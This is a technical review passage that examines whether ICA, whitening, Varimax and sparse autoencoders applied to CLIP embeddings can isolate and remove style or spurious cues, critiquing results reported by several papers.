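Is there any reason to expect CLIP's embeddings to be linear mixtures of meaningful sources? Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond DAGs*, prove that they are, under certain assumptions. In their model, an image depends on factors z that it shares with its caption, such as the type of object or scene, and on others found only in the image, such as visual noise. The caption has its own version z′ of the shared factors. Both z and z′ lie on a sphere of radius one, with

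$$p(z)=\text{constant},\qquad p(z'\mid z)\propto e^{\,k\,z\cdot z'}$$

The first formula makes every point on the sphere equally likely. The second makes the caption's factors likely to be close to the image's, with k controlling how close. If training reaches its minimum, the image embedding is

$$f(x)=Az+c$$

where A is an orthogonal matrix and c is a constant vector. The embedding contains all the shared factors and none of the image-only ones, up to an unknown rotation. This is more specific than the theorem of Daunhawer and colleagues, which allowed a nonlinear mixture of the shared properties. Both theorems predict that CLIP keeps a style or place that captions mention.

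The proof has three steps:

1. At the minimum, the two encoders agree on every image and its caption. The image encoder therefore can't depend on anything that the caption doesn't share.
2. The loss then measures the mismatch between the true distribution of captions for each image and the distribution that the embeddings imply. It is smallest when the two distributions are equal.
3. For them to be equal, the inner products of the embeddings must be proportional to those of the factors. Only a rotation or reflection of the sphere achieves this, apart from a change of scale.

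The first step, as written, is too strong because it requires the encoders to agree on every possible image-caption pair. In the model, a caption's factors can fall anywhere on the sphere, although distant points are unlikely, so such encoders would have to give all images the same embedding. The other two steps still work if both encoders compute the same function of the shared factors.

Liu and colleagues also consider factors that fill a box instead of a sphere, and a non-Euclidean distance, such as the sum of absolute differences. Only reordering, flipping and rescaling the axes preserves such distances. The embedding would then already have one factor per axis, so ICA would be unnecessary. CLIP doesn't meet this condition, because its embeddings lie on a sphere. Liu and colleagues argue that a small patch of a sphere resembles part of a box, and suggest applying PCA and then ICA.

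In simulations with ten shared factors, a linear function of the true factors explained 99.5% of the variance in the embeddings when the spherical assumptions held, and at least 88.5% when they did not. On rendered scenes, the figures for object shape and position were 97% for image embeddings and 75% for text embeddings. These tests support the claim that the mixture is linear, but they can't show whether ICA would find the right axes, because a linear fit is equally good after any rotation.

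### A sphere has no preferred axes

The theorem leaves a rotation undetermined, and ICA cannot find it under the theorem's own assumptions. Points spread evenly over a sphere have the same distribution after any rotation, so every axis is equally non-Gaussian. In 512 dimensions, the excess kurtosis along every axis is −6/514, or about −0.01, which is very close to the Gaussian value of zero.

To justify using ICA, Liu and colleagues also assume that the shared factors are mutually independent. Factors spread evenly over a sphere can't be independent, because their squares add up to one, so if one factor is 0.9, no other can exceed 0.44. The only distribution that has independent coordinates and looks the same after any rotation is a Gaussian, which ICA can't separate either.

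Real CLIP embeddings have preferred axes. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* describes a test that scores each image along the main directions of variation, then rotates each image's scores at random. If the original axes were arbitrary, the rotation would make no systematic difference. For ImageNet photographs, the original scores were far more non-Gaussian than the rotated ones. For images of noise, two versions of the test found no significant difference (p = 0.62 and 0.81).

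ICA can therefore find structure in embeddings of ordinary photographs. But the test also shows that those embeddings are not spread evenly over a sphere. The theorem assumes that they are, so it doesn't explain any success ICA has with them.

### ICA on drawings and sketches

Liu and colleagues applied ICA to frozen embeddings from four CLIP models and trained linear classifiers on one to sixteen photographs per ImageNet class. They tested the classifiers on other datasets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The table gives the results for ViT-B/16.

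| Photographs per class | ImageNet-R, no ICA | ImageNet-R, ICA | ImageNet-R, PCA then ICA | Sketch, no ICA | Sketch, ICA | Sketch, PCA then ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.3% | 28.6% | 38.9% | 16.3% | 13.9% | 19.2% |
| 2 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 49.7% | 22.1% | 22.6% | 26.7% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 55.5% | 27.6% | 28.3% | 30.2% |
| 8 | 55.9% | 61.5% | 61.9% | 32.3% | 34.2% | 35.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 65.5% | 63.9% | 35.4% | 38.8% | 38.4% |

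PCA followed by ICA improved every result in the table. ICA alone helped when there were two or more photographs per class, but with only one it lowered ImageNet-R accuracy by 1.6 to 6.0 points for all four encoders.

With sixteen photographs per class, ICA alone raised accuracy by 4.5 points on ImageNet-R, 3.3 on sketches and only 0.8 on ImageNet's own photographs. This pattern fits a classifier that has become less dependent on style. However, the benefit is evidently not specific to changes of style, since accuracy also rose by 2.9 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

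These classifiers also remain less accurate on sketches than CLIP's class prompts. Huang and colleagues measured 46.1% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch for ViT-B/16, seven points above the classifier trained with ICA on sixteen photographs per class. On ImageNet's photographs, that classifier was slightly more accurate, at 68.0% against 66.7% for zero-shot CLIP.

### The rotation can't explain the gains

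These improvements can't have come from the rotation that distinguishes ICA from ordinary whitening. If R is a rotation and z and z′ are two whitened embeddings, then

$$(Rz)\cdot(Rz')=z\cdot z'$$

The rotation preserves every length, distance and cosine similarity, so searches and nearest-neighbour classifiers give the same results with or without it.

As with the map of Mertia and colleagues, the linear classifiers that Liu and colleagues trained could give the same scores without the rotation R if their weights changed from w to Rᵀw. Liu and colleagues penalised the sum of the squared weights, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so whitening alone would have produced classifiers with the same scores, apart from numerical error.

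The gains must therefore come from whitening or from keeping only some of the components. Liu and colleagues kept 300 components when they used ICA alone. For the combined method, they reduced the embeddings to 500 components with PCA, then kept 160 or 200 in the ICA step. But the FastICA software they used already starts with PCA and keeps the strongest components, so with standard settings, reducing to 500 beforehand doesn't change which 160 or 200 it keeps. For these classifiers, the two methods differ only in the number of components kept.

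This could explain the failure with one photograph per class. If Liu and colleagues fitted ICA to the labelled examples, as their description suggests, they estimated 300 variances from only 1,000 photographs. Whitening would magnify noise in the weaker components, and keeping only 160 components would avoid some of this. With 16,000 photographs, the estimates are better and the extra components can be useful, which may be why ICA alone did better than the combined method on ImageNet-R.

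A direct check would whiten the embeddings and keep the same number of components but omit the ICA rotation. Liu and colleagues report no such comparison. The closest evidence is from Koo-Fu CLIP, where whitening with class labels improved nearest-average accuracy on ImageNet by four points without ICA rotation.

### Causal CLIP Adapter

A rotation can matter if the method that follows treats the axes separately. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Disentanglement and Cross-Modal Alignment for Enhanced Few-Shot Learning*, use a penalty that does this in their Causal CLIP Adapter. They reason that only a few hidden factors matter for any given set of classes. If each factor has its own axis, a classifier needs non-zero weights on only a few axes, which makes it less likely to overfit a handful of examples.

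The method works as follows:

1. Fit FastICA to the embeddings of 100,000 ImageNet images, 100 per class, and use the resulting matrix for every other dataset too.
2. Apply this matrix to the labelled examples and to the image being classified.
3. Pass the labelled examples through a small adapter, a square matrix that starts as the identity. Training penalises the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which pushes many of them to zero.
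4. Score each class by the image's similarity to its labelled examples.
5. Add scores from comparisons between the original CLIP image embedding and the text embeddings of the classes.

The penalty in step 3 depends on the choice of axes. For example, the weights (1, 0) have absolute values that sum to 1, but a 45-degree rotation turns them into (0.71, 0.71), which sum to 1.41. A rotation that gives each useful factor its own axis could therefore help this adapter, even though it leaves all similarities unchanged.

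Before training, the adapter is the identity and can't benefit from the rotation. Averaged over eleven datasets, the untrained version was slightly less accurate than Tip-Adapter, an earlier method that compares images with labelled examples in the original embedding space. After training, the Causal CLIP Adapter beat the trained Tip-Adapter on all eleven datasets.

Jiang and colleagues then removed or froze parts of the full method, with the following average accuracies.

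| Version | 1 example per class | 4 examples per class | 16 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 66.0% | 72.1% | 77.6% |
| Without ICA | 64.9% | 70.3% | 76.0% |
| Adapter not trained | 65.2% | 70.8% | 75.8% |
| Text classifier not trained | 65.1% | 71.3% | 77.0% |
| Without mixed image-text features | 65.8% | 72.0% | 77.4% |

ICA adds 1.1 to 1.8 points in the table, but the version without ICA also lacks whitening, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Replacing the ICA matrix with whitening alone, with the same penalty, would show how much ICA's rotation contributes.

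The evidence on style is limited. With sixteen examples per class, the trained adapter reached 35.9% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 35.0% for the trained Tip-Adapter and 36.6% for the untrained adapter. If sparse weights had made the adapter ignore style, training should have improved its accuracy on sketches.

Jiang and colleagues warn that ICA can disturb the match between images and texts. Applying a matrix U to an image embedding changes its score against a prompt from x·t to (Ux)·t. Applying U to the prompt as well would restore the scores if U were a pure rotation, but U also includes whitening. Their method avoids the problem by comparing text with the original image embeddings.

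### Which axis is style?

To delete style, one has to identify its axis. Liu and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct celebrity face photographs from their ICA coordinates, then changed one coordinate at a time and looked at the resulting pictures. They found 16 interpretable attributes this way. A person has to inspect the axes, and the method hasn't been tested for removing shortcuts.

If the same axes appeared in different models, a label for an axis in one model could be reused in another. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied ICA separately to embeddings of 100,000 ImageNet images from five networks, one of them a CLIP-style model. They paired axes from different networks by how strongly the images' scores along them correlated. The ICA axes matched well, and much better than principal components paired in the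 same way, so the pairing procedure alone can't explain the difference.

They labelled the image axes with the ImageNet classes that had the highest average scores, so the experiment mainly shows that different networks share axes related to class. It doesn't establish that the networks share an axis for sketches or paintings, because ImageNet has few of them.

For word embeddings, Yamagiwa and colleagues also compared rotations of whitened data. They took the words with the highest values on an axis and measured how clearly a random extra word stood out from them. The score was 1.57 for ICA, 1.13 for PCA and 1.04 for whitening with C^(−1/2). All three give the same similarities between words, so the score measures how interpretable the axes are, which matters when choosing an axis to delete.

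Even interpretable axes may remain dependent on each other. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, multiplied each word's squared scores on two axes and averaged the products over all words. For independent axes with variance 1, the average would be 1. It was 1.93 for an axis about dishes and another about beer, and 2.32 for one about DNA and another about acids. Many words score highly on both axes in these pairs.

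Those results are for words, but axes for cows and pasture could easily be related in the same way in image embeddings. ICA would make their scores uncorrelated over the images it was fitted to, but it couldn't guarantee that deleting the pasture axis would leave the evidence for cows intact.

ICA can also be used without naming any axes. In *Unsupervised Synthetic Image Attribution*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to match AI-generated images with the original training images that influenced them. The two kinds of image differ systematically, as photographs and sketches do. The method fits a separate ICA matrix to each kind so that both sets of embeddings follow the same distribution of independent components.

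With two matrices, the order of the components matters, because the third axis for generated images might correspond to the tenth for originals. The method therefore initialises both the matrix for generated images, H_S, and the matrix for originals, H_E, to the identity, and penalises the difference between H_E H_Sᵀ and the identity. The paper reports that the method outperforms supervised alternatives on a large benchmark, although it uses no matched pairs for training.

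The penalty limits how much ICA can help. If it reached zero, every inner product between a generated image and an original would be the same as before ICA, so only the lengths of the vectors could change the cosine similarities. Any further gain requires changing those inner products. The method also requires knowing which images are generated, just as a version for sketches would require knowing which images are sketches.

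### Fifty concepts

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* goes further than testing for preferred axes. It uses them to remove background cues, in a method closely related to ICA:

1. Find the 50 strongest directions in a set of image embeddings with singular value decomposition.
2. Apply a Varimax rotation, which makes most scores nearly zero.
3. Compare each axis, or concept, with text descriptions to find out which concepts are spurious.
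4. Set the scores for the spurious concepts to zero and rebuild the embeddings from the rest.

For Waterbirds, each description names a kind of bird and a kind of background. A concept counts as spurious if the descriptions closest to it share a background but name different birds. The method thus gets its directions from images and uses text to identify which ones are unwanted.

With ViT-B/32, the results on three datasets were as follows.

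| Embeddings | Waterbirds, overall | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | iWildCam, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8% | 38.1% | 74.2% | 6.2% |
| Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | 85.5% | 39.0% | 74.9% | 3.8% |
| Rebuilt without spurious concepts | 89.6% | 60.7% | 75.1% | 18.8% |

In the middle row, which serves as a control, reducing the embeddings to 50 dimensions barely changes worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, so almost all of the 22.6-point gain comes from removing the selected concepts. There is no similar control for the rotation, such as removing unrotated components chosen by the same descriptions.

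The Waterbirds figures may be hard to compare with other results. The paper lists 4,795 images, which is the size of the training set. If the accuracies are for those images, landbirds on land make up 73% of the images behind the overall figure, and one of the four groups has only 56 images. On CelebA, the paper uses eyeglasses as the unwanted cue, while most other papers use gender.

On iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera pictures with 182 classes, overall accuracy tripled, but accuracy averaged equally over the classes was only 0.6%. A model that always chose the same class would score 0.5% on that measure. Overall accuracy may have risen just because CLIP chose a common class more often.

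The Varimax rotation finds the true concepts if the images' scores on them are independent and have positive excess kurtosis. Concepts that are absent from most images and strong in a few, such as bamboo forest, have positive excess kurtosis, but an even split between photos and sketches does not. In the balanced four-animal example, class and style both have an excess kurtosis of −2, so Varimax would choose the diagonals, each of which mixes the two. ICA separates class from style in this case because it works with large negative kurtosis as well as positive.

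### More directions than dimensions

ICA and Varimax find at most as many axes as the embedding has dimensions. CLIP may well represent more concepts than that. A sparse code allows this by describing each embedding as a sum of only a few directions from a much larger dictionary:

$$x\approx\sum_{j=1}^{l} z_j f_j$$

Here l can be much larger than the number of dimensions, but most of the activations zⱼ are zero for any one image. The directions fⱼ can't all be perpendicular when they outnumber the dimensions.

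*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* compares its method with SpLiCE, an earlier one whose dictionary consists of word embeddings. The paper proves that a fixed dictionary causes unavoidable errors if no weighted sums of its words reproduce the true concepts. But a dictionary with thousands of varied words normally spans the whole space, so weighted sums of its words can reproduce those concepts. SpLiCE's errors are more likely to come from allowing only a few words per image.

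A sparse autoencoder instead learns the dictionary. It is a small network that converts an embedding into a long list of activations, then rebuilds the embedding from them. The network is trained to reconstruct embeddings accurately with few non-zero activations. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature.

Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, use such features to remove shortcuts from image embeddings. Their method, DIAL, starts from the names of the unwanted cues, such as "male" and "female" for the CelebA hair-colour task:

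1. Use CLIP's prompts to divide the images into those that show the cue and those that don't.
2. Give each feature a score, equal to the difference in its average activation between the two sets times its cosine similarity to the cue's text embedding.
3. Select the highest-scoring features until they account for a chosen share of the total score, then discard those that fit poorly with the rest.
4. Find images that the shortcut has probably affected, because they lie far from the average of their predicted class or disagree with their neighbours.
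5. Project the span of the selected features out of those images' embeddings, fully or in part.

The scoring in step 2 is stricter than using the text vector alone, because it requires a feature to be more active when the cue is present and to point in a similar direction to the text vector for the cue's name. But CLIP's text vector for a place also reflects the animals that live there, as Dai and Joshi found for pasture and cows. A feature for waterbirds could therefore score highly for "water background" on both criteria.

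A second version, DIAL+, doesn't need the names of the cues. It sets each feature's activation to zero and checks whether the predicted class changes. The features whose removal most often changes the prediction in the images from step 4 count as spurious. Removing a feature for a duck's bill could also change a prediction, so the method depends on choosing the right images. It chooses them using CLIP's own labels. With ViT-L/14, those labels are wrong for two-thirds of the worst Waterbirds group.

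The table shows worst-group accuracy, including the calibrated projection of Chuang and colleagues in the same test.

| Dataset and encoder | Zero-shot | Calibrated projection | DIAL | DIAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 55.0% | 52.8% | 42.3% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 58.6% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.9% | 77.9% | 83.5% | 83.4% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.4% | 77.7% | 85.2% | 85.2% |

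DIAL beat the calibrated projection in three of the four comparisons. DIAL+ nearly matched DIAL or slightly beat it in three of them, but with the smaller encoder on Waterbirds it gained less than a point over zero-shot classification. Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that land and water backgrounds are too varied for a short description to capture. That may explain DIAL's modest gain there, but not DIAL+'s, because DIAL+ uses no description.

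### Switching a feature off or projecting it out

A feature known to be spurious can be removed by setting its activation to zero or by projecting its direction out of the embedding. Suppose the class feature is (1, 0), the background feature is (0.6, 0.8), and an image has an activation of 0.5 for each. Its embedding is (0.8, 0.4). Setting the background activation to zero leaves (0.5, 0), with the class part intact. Projecting out the background direction leaves (0.32, −0.24), which has lost about a third of the class part because the two features are not orthogonal.

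Setting the feature's activation to zero looks better in this example, but it leaves part of the background in place if the autoencoder has also captured some of the background in other, similar features. A projection removes everything along that feature's direction, whichever feature it came from.

In tests by Yalavarthi and colleagues, projection was much more effective than setting activations to zero. They offer the same explanation, and acknowledge that projection can damage useful features close to the spurious ones. In the 50-concept method, the concepts are perpendicular, so setting a score to zero is the same as projecting out that concept's direction.

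Yalavarthi and colleagues also tested DIAL in searches of face photographs with text queries. They scored how far the mix of people in the top 1,000 results differed from an even mix. DIAL lowered the gender score from 0.30 to 0.11, so the over-represented gender appeared 12% more often than in an even split, down from 35%. The age score fell from 1.32 to 0.95, and the ethnicity score from 0.61 to 0.32.

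DIAL changes the image embeddings, so it could also be used for searches that compare images with each other, although these tests used only text queries. SEM, the sparse-code method that did well with prompts on UrbanCars, edits only the class prompts, so two photographs with the same background remain as similar as before.
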